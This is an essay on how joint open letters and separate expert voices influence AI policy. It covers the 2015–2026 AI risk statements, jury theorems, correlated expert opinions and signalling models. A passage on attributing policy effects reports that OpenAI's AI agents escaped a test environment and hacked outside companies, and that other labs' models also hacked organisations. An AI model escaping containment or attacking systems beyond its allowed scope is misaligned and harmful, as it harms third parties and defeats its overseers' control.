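# Joint statements and separate expert voices in AI policy

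## Two ways for experts to address government

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) depend on advice from university scientists, engineers at AI companies, and staff of research institutes and campaign groups, who know the technology better than officials do. Many of these experts want governments to act on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Their worries range from AI-assisted cyberattacks to systems that people could no longer control.

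Experts have two basic ways to make their case to government. They can publish a joint statement, which is one text under all their names, or they can speak separately, with each person or organisation arguing its own view in its own words. An official can quickly see from a joint statement that many people accept the same sentences, but not whether they agree on anything else. Separate voices offer more detail and more reasons, but the official has to work out how far the speakers agree.

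The same people often sign joint statements and also speak separately. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a week when this happened. On 24 July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter organised by Microsoft in defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not sign, and published its own position three days later. The next day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined employees of rival companies in signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development.

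### Who speaks, and what a name commits them to

In an open letter from individuals, each signatory speaks as a private person, even if a job title appears beside their name. Signing commits them to the published text, but not to other signatories' reasons or to any policy that somebody later derives from it. Among the personal comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. People with either view could sign because the request was only for tools. Some committed themselves to even less by signing anonymously. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made on the day of publication, in *Pacing the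 Frontier*, has 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134.

A missing signature is harder to interpret. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticised a March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, then signed a one-sentence warning about extinction two months later. He had objected to the first letter's text, not its subject.

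When an organisation signs a letter, it speaks as an institution. Its leaders put its reputation behind the text, and an official can hold them to it at the next meeting, but the official learns little from the signature about what each member or employee thinks. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the campaign group Pause AI and the American Federation of Teachers, few of whose teachers will have read it. Personal and institutional signatures are also harder to tell apart when the signatory runs the institution. *Pacing the Frontier* was a statement by employees, but in Nolan's paraphrase Wildeford soon moved on to what "the companies" were looking for.

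A consensus report is an assessment of evidence that an appointed panel writes under fixed rules for review and agreement. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel speaks as a body, and each author signs on to the judgement that the report states the evidence fairly, even if they would have worded some passages differently. Panel members are appointed before they have reached any findings, whereas the signatories of an open letter volunteer after reading the text.

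The remaining form is uncoordinated advocacy, in which each expert or organisation speaks only for itself. After world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, replied for the Future of Life Institute alone, welcoming the calls for pacing and coordination and asking for practical solutions. Dissenters often speak this way too. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, did not sign an October 2026 letter on containing AI systems that 400 scientists signed, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). He argues that the security incidents behind the letter were engineering failures. Organisations can also lobby as a coalition without signing a joint statement.

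### AI statements from 2015 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, organised the earliest of the well-known AI letters. Dozens of attendees at its conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 signed the letter, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories when the letter appeared on 11 January. The letter had nearly 7,000 by the time *AI Magazine* printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the Institute's page later showed 11,251.

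The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research on making AI systems do "what we want them to do" and included a document of possible research directions, but proposed no law. LeCun signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who disagreed with him over the 2026 letter. Four days after publication, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, another signatory, gave $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's recommendations. He had also attended the conference, which may have influenced his donation as much as the letter did.

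Two years later the Future of Life Institute tried to produce something more detailed. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the method. Staff gathered views from existing reports on AI, condensed them into draft principles, and surveyed the people due to attend a conference at Asilomar, California. At the conference in January 2017, small groups revised the draft, sometimes producing rival versions of one principle. A final survey then measured support for each version, and the organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants backed.

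The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that AI systems able to improve themselves recursively must be under strict control. Nearly all describe what should happen without specifying which authority should ensure it.

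The 90% rule makes the exercise look a little like a consensus report, but no appointed panel assessed evidence, and anyone could sign afterwards. The rule also measured agreement only among the people the organisers brought together. Blue and Hogan, two Canadian scholars, count the principles among that decade's "industry-driven" ones and note that many signatories were wealthy and powerful. Dan Weld, a supporter and computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but told the Future of Life Institute that "this principle bothers me" because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was close.

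The main statements, with the short names that some of them go by below:

- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute's letter on research priorities.
- January 2017: the Asilomar principles.
- March 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter), for a halt of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement), a single sentence.
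- October 2023: *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute on three US policies.
- February 2024: a letter from The Elders, the Future of Life Institute and others to world leaders on existential threats.
- Autumn 2025: the *Statement on Superintelligence*, for a conditional ban on developing it.
- March 2026: *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from unions, faith groups and AI safety groups, among others.
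- 24 July 2026: *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, from 235 companies.
- 28 July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*, from employees of frontier AI companies.
- 13 October 2026: the containment letter, from 400 scientists, on isolating AI models capable of cyberattacks.

### Three stages of policy

A policy effect is a change in what government attends to, proposes or enacts that would not have happened otherwise. An effect on attention, which political scientists call agenda-setting, gets officials working on an issue. An effect on proposals changes the measures or wording in a draft. An effect on what is enacted appears in a law, a budget or an order.

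California offers a small example of all three. The extinction statement received attention there when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis for a hearing that July, quoted it in full six weeks after its publication. The resolution under consideration, ACR 96, reproduced all 23 Asilomar principles, so the principles had supplied the content of a proposal. The legislature had already adopted a virtually identical resolution in 2018, and AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists ACR 96 as enacted too. In both resolutions, lawmakers expressed support for the principles as guiding values but imposed no legal duties.

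A researcher who studies only the final vote can miss influence that interest groups had earlier. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, the political scientist Dür (2008) imagines a European directive that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had already shaped the draft before the European Commission approved it. Attention also does not necessarily lead to policy change. Around the time of the containment letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the EU's AI Act was already sufficient for the risk of rogue systems, The News International reported.

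### Why effects are hard to attribute

Experts tend to write letters when concern is already rising, and whatever raised it may also influence officials. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and suggested that developers might have to pace their work. *Pacing the Frontier* came out one week after the disclosure. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) says that Anthropic, Meta and Google also reported that their models had hacked other organisations. The scientists behind the containment letter cited such failures as their reason for writing.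 If a government then tightens its rules, the incidents could explain both the letters and the rules.

Policy may also be changing before anyone signs a letter. By late July, as Nolan noted, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and had delayed the full release of one of OpenAI's. Further restrictions in August would have been unsurprising even without a letter.

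Officials also make use of expert statements. On 4 August Representative Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*, endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. He argued from the hacking incidents that AI needs "clear, mandatory rules of the road", and gave this as his reason for supporting the letter. Its signatories had not asked for mandatory rules. He may have changed his mind on reading the letter, or he may have seen it as support for a view he already held. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued in September, calls the incidents a "warning shot", but the state lawmakers who issued it had already been sponsoring such laws.

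Boswell, who has studied how governments use research on immigration, gives a reason to expect this pattern. Officials sometimes use research to adjust a policy, to look competent, or to back a claim they are already making. They have good reason to publicise it in the last two cases, but they gain little by mentioning research that changed a policy and may prefer not to. Whether officials cite research publicly is therefore only weak evidence of whether it affected policy.

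Opposing pressure also makes influence harder to judge. Dür points out that a group may fail to move a decision toward its position but still prevent a worse one. Willison reads the open-weights letter as an attempt to prevent limits on downloadable models. If no limits follow, the letter may have prevented them, or officials may never have intended any.

### What would count as evidence

Good initial evidence of a letter's influence would be dated records showing that an official opposed a measure before the letter and supported it afterwards, with little else happening in between. Gottheimer's statement shows only his position after the letter. For *Pacing the Frontier*, the useful records would come from the week between OpenAI's disclosure and the letter, when officials knew about the hacking but had not yet seen the signatures.

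Borrowed wording can establish where an idea came from, as it clearly does for ACR 96. But lawmakers copy most freely when they have nothing to lose, and no organisation registered support for or opposition to that resolution. Distinctive wording in a binding law that companies had fought would be much stronger evidence of influence.

Accounts from officials and lobbyists are useful but biased. Lobbyists exaggerate their influence to impress members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, while decision-makers like to deny that anyone influenced them. Dür notes that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each attribute great influence to the other. An internal memo from the time of the decision is better evidence than an interview years later, when people remember events as neater than they were.

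The best way to show what would have happened anyway is to compare similar cases, and the California resolutions allow a rough comparison. The 2018 version passed without a single "no" vote five years before the extinction statement, so the 2023 version probably would have passed without that statement. Researchers need the same kind of baseline for lobbying in general, because some groups get what they want without asking. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a study based on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities, starts by noting that little is known about how often this happens.

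Dür thinks that researchers should not exaggerate the difficulty, and recommends combining several methods so that the weaknesses of any one do not decide the result. Comparisons are hard to find for AI letters because most appear online, where every government can read them at once, leaving few places that a letter did not reach.

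## How much evidence a list of signatures carries

An official who receives an open letter has to decide how much to believe it. A thousand signatures are far stronger evidence than six separate submissions if each signatory worked out a view alone. But if most of the thousand read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues, the six submissions may be about as strong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

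In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result, which concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every member has the same chance of being right, better than 50% and independent of how the others do, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the (odd-numbered) group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%.

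Mistakes cancel out only when different people make different mistakes, so the weight of many opinions depends heavily on their independence. In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann show how easily independence fails with the example of jurors who see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. The jurors never speak to each other, but their verdicts are still correlated because the same sunshine affects all of them, and secret ballots do not help. In a companion paper, *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, they call the independence condition "notoriously violated". *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared working conditions, all common among AI researchers, as causes that push many votes the same way.

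They also work out what happens to the theorem without it. They call a problem "easy" if the available evidence points towards the truth and "hard" if it misleads. In one of their examples, a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that has given a false negative, and adding more doctors makes the wrong diagnosis look more certain. In their version of the theorem, the accuracy of a very large majority approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. If the evidence misleads on one question in five, the majority of even a million voters will be wrong about that often. This version assumes that people do as badly on hard problems as they do well on easy ones. If they do worse than that on hard problems, larger groups can be less reliable than small ones even when most problems are easy.

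The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. One such question is whether AI systems will soon do most AI research, although nobody can check the answer yet. Whether a government should pay to prepare for it depends partly on values. Signatures are therefore easier to treat as evidence for a letter's factual claims than for its requests.

### The effective number of opinions

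Statisticians can measure how much information is lost when opinions are correlated by calculating the effective number of opinions, which is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as the correlated group. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones, and that the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

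The derivation takes three steps, which *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets out for agents that vote. Suppose each of n experts gives an estimate, and the errors all have the same variance v. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance of v/n. If every pair of errors has the correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger, at v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting this equal to the variance that a smaller independent group would have gives

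effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number is n when ρ is zero and falls to one when ρ is one, because everybody then makes the same error. For any fixed ρ in between, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many people join.

In an invented example, 1,000 people sign a letter, and their errors have an average correlation of 0.2. Six organisations write separately, and their errors have an average correlation of 0.05. The table gives results for both groups and some variations.

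| Group | Number | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 10 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Signatories | 100 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Signatories | 1,000 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Signatories | 10,000 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Signatories | 1,000 | 0.05 | 19.6 |
| Separate organisations | 6 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| Separate organisations | 6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The thousand signatories are worth about five independent opinions, and the six organisations are worth 4.8. The first ten signatories account for most of the letter's total, and the next 990 add only 1.4 opinions. But the comparison depends entirely on the correlations. Even if they write separately, six organisations that share a funder and advisers, and whose staff used to work together, could easily have a correlation of 0.2, and would then be worth three independent opinions.

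*Bridging Dependence* (2026) studies groups in which each member copies an opinion leader with some probability. In the simplest case, where everyone's votes vary as much as the leader's, the correlation between two members' votes is the square of that probability. A correlation of 0.2 therefore means that each member copies the leader about 45% of the time, and 0.05 means about 22%.

Measured correlations between human experts are often much higher. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the sources of these correlations and found that the overlap between the pieces of information experts use matters most. In one experiment they describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five facts, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. They cite studies with correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in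 medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile.

This conclusion may be too pessimistic. With a correlation of 0.60, the formula would make the thirteen forecasters worth only 1.6 people. But good forecasters' answers also resemble each other because they are all close to the truth, so the ρ in the formula should be the correlation between errors, which researchers can measure only when they know the right answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured it for 21 AI judges that checked product descriptions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6. The correlation was 0.53 between judges built on the same family of models and 0.34 between families. AI judges are not people, but colleagues at one company may well make similar errors too, and an eleventh signatory from a new employer may be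 worth more than an eleventh from the same one. Hogarth, whose 1978 model Broomell and Budescu discuss, similarly concluded that a new panel member who lowers the average correlation can be more useful than one with a better individual record.

The way organisers collect signatures can also raise the correlation. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) notes that when people see each other's judgements before giving their own, the judgements become more alike and the group can become less accurate. People who sign a letter after publication can see everyone who signed before them.

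The formula assumes that all the experts are equally good, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the official averages numerical estimates. Clemen and Winkler concentrated on errors with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which they thought a reasonable approximation in practice. The formula does not give the accuracy of a majority vote. *The Phases of Hierarchy* considers a group in which, with some probability, everyone copies the same opinion, and otherwise everyone judges independently. Suppose that probability is 0.2 and each person is right 60% of the time. With 1,000 people, the majority is almost always right when they judge independently and right 60% of the time when they copy, so it is right about 92% of the time overall. The majority of five independent voters of the same quality would be right only 68% of the time. So "about five opinions" is a useful warning against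 being impressed by a long list, but an official should not treat the number as exact.

### When a letter should change an official's mind

A letter is evidence for a claim only if it would probably have drawn fewer signatures had the claim been false. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. The odds that a claim is true given the evidence equal the odds before the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

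Suppose an official thinks it 30% likely that AI will soon automate most AI research, and then receives a letter predicting this, signed by 1,000 people. If the organisers had a 90% chance of finding 1,000 signatories when the claim is true and a 60% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the official should move from 30% to 39%. If the chance when the claim is false was 9% instead of 60%, the ratio is 10 and the official should move to 81%. If the organisers were equally likely to find 1,000 signatories either way, the official should stay at 30%.

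The official therefore needs to know how hard the names were to collect. A well-funded group with a large mailing list can collect 1,000 names for many claims, true or false. A thousand names from a field of 2,000 specialists are much harder to collect and are stronger evidence.

A list of signatures is better evidence of what the signatories think than of whether they are right. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that even readers who reject the request in *Pacing the Frontier* should accept that many employees of the major AI companies expect automated research to accelerate soon. This is a modest inference, since over a thousand of them signed a text about that possibility. To infer from their worry that the danger is real, a reader also needs a view about how well they can forecast.

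Some people also sign for reasons that have little to do with informing an official. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. A letter could create common knowledge among AI companies even if its readers already believed every word and so got no new evidence about AI from it.

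### Who was asked, and who declined

The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. The AI researcher Andrew Trask made a rough count for *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, the day of publication, and thezvi reproduces his count.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
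| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | about 4% |

Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for company names, which could also count a company named in a comment or job title. The employee numbers come from self-reported employers on LinkedIn, so they include staff who don't work on AI research and miss anyone without a profile. The Google figure can cover only a small part of the company, but some signatories list their employer simply as Google. The rates are accurate enough to show that a small minority signed at each company, but small differences between companies would mean little.

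Some of the 96% of employees who did not sign may have agreed with the text but never been asked. According to thezvi, the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, and far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. If the organisers had asked everybody, 4% would be a poor result, but if they had asked only 2,600 people, the 1,095 signatures would mean that 42% of those asked had agreed. Without a record of the invitations, the proportion of employees who supported the text could be almost anything above 4%.

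The differences between companies have several possible explanations too. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed, which may have made signing feel safe, or even expected, for their staff. The organisers may have had more friends there, or Anthropic may attract people who already worry about AI. About half of the signatures Trask counted came from Anthropic, so the signers' errors are probably more correlated than in an evenly spread list. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was the only company thezvi found conspicuously missing. A few signatures from there could have been more informative than another fifty from Anthropic.

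Bayes' rule also applies to missing names. Suppose that 5% of the employees who support a text sign it and no opponents do. A supporter's name is then missing 95% of the time and an opponent's 100% of the time, so a missing name is hardly evidence of opposition. If 90% of supporters sign when the organisers approach them directly, then among the people approached, an opponent's name is ten times as likely to be missing as a supporter's. An official who wants to draw conclusions from missing names therefore needs the list of people who were approached. Even then, a refusal may concern only the wording, as Sam Altman's objection to the pause letter did.

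### Signatories with interests of their own

The calculations so far treat signatures as honest reports. But signatories usually want something, and they know officials are watching the count. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem with signalling models, in which people act partly to influence someone who knows less than they do.

Susanne Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) is an early example. In her model, each citizen knows something about how well the current policy works and can protest at some personal sacrifice. The political leader sees only how many people turn up. Extremists protest whatever they know, so the leader learns nothing from their presence. Moderates think protest is worth the sacrifice only when their information points against the current policy. A sensible leader therefore subtracts the number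 of extremists who would have come anyway and responds to the rest.

On this view, an official should give most attention to signatures that nobody expected. A campaign group that has demanded AI limits for years would sign another letter about them in almost any circumstances. A signature from somebody whose income depends on faster development is more surprising. Signatures also carry more evidence when signing could harm the signer, because people who hardly care are then unlikely to sign. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* could have been risky for an employee acting alone, but much less so after both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

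An official can't always tell which policy would benefit a signer. An AI company's employees could lose money if development slows, or gain if new rules keep smaller competitors out. The official has to guess at the signer's motive before deciding how much to discount the signature.

Marco Battaglini's *Public Protests and Policy Making* (2017) examines petitions as well as protests. It finds that when each citizen has only weak information, and citizens and the policymaker disagree about how much evidence justifies action, a petition may convey nothing, however many people sign it.

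This happens because a strategic signatory thinks about the situation in which one more name would change the decision. For example, an official will act if a danger seems at least 50% likely, while the experts would like action at 20%. Each expert has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. One expert has evidence against the danger, but sees that another signature would bring the official exactly to 50%. Given the other experts' choices and the contrary evidence, this expert puts the danger at 31%, which is still above 20%, and so signs anyway. Every other expert reasons the same way and signs regardless of their evidence, so the official, who realises this, ignores the petition.

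Better evidence can restore the petition's value. If each expert's private evidence is right 80% of the time, the same expert would put the danger at only 6% and not sign. The official can then learn from the number of signatures, even though the two sides still want action at different thresholds. In Battaglini's model, a growing population can reveal everything the policymaker needs to know if citizens' information is precise enough relative to the conflict. If their information is less precise, social media may still help by letting citizens pool what they know before deciding whether to sign.

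Few real signatories calculate like this, and many would refuse to sign a sentence they thought was false. But the model describes a familiar temptation to sign a doubtful claim because the policy seems good. It also gives officials a reason to prefer separate submissions when interests conflict, provided the submissions contain evidence. Officials can examine a test result even if it comes from someone with an obvious motive, but they can learn very little from that person's signature alone.

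### Whether laypeople should count experts

Philosophers have disagreed about counting experts even when nobody is being strategic. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice should choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice could check which of them has more experts on their side, but Goldman warns that the extra experts may add nothing. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, right or wrong, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Another believer adds weight only if they are more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

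David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that this principle does not hold in general, because followers may have had good reasons for choosing whom to follow. If several doctors defer completely to one specialist, a patient learns that people who can judge specialists trust this one. Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, and points to information cascades, in which people copy those who acted before them and ignore their own information. But he gives a qualified defence of the practice for people who have little else to go on.

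If someone signed mainly because Geoffrey Hinton had, their signature adds no evidence under Goldman's argument. Under Coady's, it adds some if the signatory can judge Hinton's reliability better than the official can, as a machine-learning researcher probably could and an actor probably could not. Coady's argument is stronger here, but the copied signatures are evidence only about Hinton's judgement in general, so they don't help the official tell whether Hinton is right this time.

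In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Finnur Dellsén argues that, for a layperson, a consensus with some dissent is often stronger evidence than unanimity. A few dissenters suggest that members of the field are free to make up their own minds, while perfect agreement may be a sign that they conform.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Twenty experts are each right 70% of the time. An official gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and sees a 10% chance that all twenty copy one colleague rather than judging separately. If all twenty endorse the claim, copying is by far the most likely explanation, because twenty people judging separately would rarely all agree. The official should then be only about 70% sure of the claim. If seventeen endorse it and three reject it, they cannot all have copied one person, and the official can be more than 99.99% sure. Real groups can conform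 without agreeing completely, so a real dissenter would provide less reassurance than in this example.

Simulations of AI advisers support the same conclusion. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all fourteen are wrong together about five times in 100 million. If the underlying quantity that determines who errs has a correlation of 0.2 between advisers, this happens about once in 2,000 times, roughly 10,000 times as often.

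Open letters are hard to assess by Dellsén's standard because they are designed to list only people who agree, which makes them look unanimous. Officials have to learn about dissent from other sources, such as Yann LeCun's public objections to the containment letter, and they still need some idea of how many others share his view.

### Separate discoveries

Experts can also agree because they have separately found the same kind of thing, which gives an official evidence that signatures cannot. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had found weaknesses "separately" while testing unreleased AI models. The companies reported them to the US government before announcing them.

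This joint statement had only two names on it, but its force does not depend on the number of names, because a competent cryptographer who has the details can check whether an encryption method has a mathematical weakness. This also makes it less important that the two companies have similar models and similarly trained staff. Shared training could lead both of them to overlook the same flaw, but a careful check would still expose a false proof.

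Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the finding before the companies spoke publicly. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. The British confirmation therefore adds another institution's judgement, but not a third discovery.

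The public is in a weaker position than the two governments. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They also did not say in their statement whether they found the same weaknesses or different ones. Readers without security clearance have to trust two companies and some government agencies that have all been in contact, so there are fewer independent opinions than institutions.

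The companies' actions are further evidence. Both had planned to switch their own systems to newer encryption standards several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Such a change is expensive, and would make little sense if they doubted their findings. The institutions agree that the weaknesses are real, but the British agency kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse stressed that there was no immediate threat.

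Most claims in AI risk letters are forecasts, which nobody can check before the event, but some of the claims behind them can be checked now. In her comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, referred to CyberGym and ExploitGym, two evaluations in which AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in real software. An official who doubts her can ask another team to run the same evaluations.

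## How a joint text is drafted and signed

Someone first has to draft the joint statement and decide who may sign it. Stronger requests usually attract fewer signatories, so the organisers have to choose between asking for more and having more names.

### What the drafter gives up

Suppose a drafter is considering three demands and approaches 1,000 experts. Of these, 900 accept the weakest demand, that the government should monitor how fast frontier AI is advancing. Six hundred accept the next, that companies should have to pass outside tests before releasing a frontier model. Only 150 accept the strongest, that companies should stop training more capable models until such tests exist. Suppose also that everyone who accepts a stronger demand accepts the weaker ones.

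| Text | Signatures | What the drafter gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 900 | Officials cannot see that 600 of these experts also want tests and 150 want a halt. |
| Monitoring and tests | 600 | The 300 who want only monitoring drop out, and officials still cannot see the support for a halt. |
| Monitoring, tests and a halt | 150 | Another 450 drop out, and officials may conclude that few experts want any action. |

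Which text is best depends on how much the drafter values each demand. If all signatories count equally, the middle text is better than the weakest when a signature for tests is worth more than 1.5 times a signature for monitoring. The strongest text is better than the middle one only when a signature for a halt is worth more than four times a signature for tests.

Losing those names may weaken the statement as evidence less than it seems. If the signatories' errors have an average correlation of 0.2, then by the formula for the effective number of opinions, 900 signatures count as 5.0 independent opinions and 150 count as 4.9. But the 150 who want a halt probably have more in common with each other than the 900 do, and at a correlation of 0.4 they would count as only 2.5. Weakening a text to attract more signatories therefore adds little evidence if they resemble the existing ones, but may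 add a lot if they are a different kind of person.

A longer text, like a stronger one, attracts fewer signatures, because each extra clause gives somebody a new reason to refuse. If 95% of experts accept any given clause, and their objections to different clauses are unrelated, only 18% will accept every clause in a 33-clause text. Real objections overlap, and many people will sign a text despite disliking a clause or two, so the true loss is smaller.

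Drafters can also use a word that signers understand differently. If the text in the example had asked for "proper controls", supporters of monitoring and supporters of a halt might both have signed, but an official would not know which controls they wanted.

### Four texts from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly. The letter also asked for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks on AI-generated media and public money for safety research. An expert who supported all these other measures but opposed the pause could not sign for those measures alone.

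The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several AI-focused campaign groups and AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Everyone else saw the text only when the Institute asked them to sign. Most signatories of an open letter can only sign the finished text or decline, whereas governments approve the summaries of UN climate reports line by line.

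The letter left "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined. In its answers to questions on 31 March, the Institute suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above an unspecified amount of computation. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Meyer reported. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), and the Institute's page later showed 31,810 signatures. Somebody had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed.

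Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published the 22-word extinction statement. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but names no policy, authority or deadline. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Fortune, as Meyer reported, that a longer statement can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details". He hoped the statement would lead others to think about policies.

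The short text attracted several people who had not signed the pause letter, including Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Meyer suspected that company leaders liked it partly because it did not limit their future options. Hendrycks may be right as well, since a text without details avoids both honest and self-interested objections. The wording does not explain every new name, though. Geoffrey Hinton also signed only the second text, but he had left Google between the two, and had avoided criticising any company while he worked there. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the pause letter but not the milder statement.

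The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) names the most prominent signatories, including three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, but gives no total number of signatures. It also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

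The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, is also short but makes a much stronger demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

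Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objected to these omissions. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, includes his exchange with supporters. Ball argued that people would be less happy to sign once they saw how such a policy would work in practice, because he thought it would require a global body with enormous power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out specific plans. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice, which is true, but Tegmark's point was about the order in which people agree on things.

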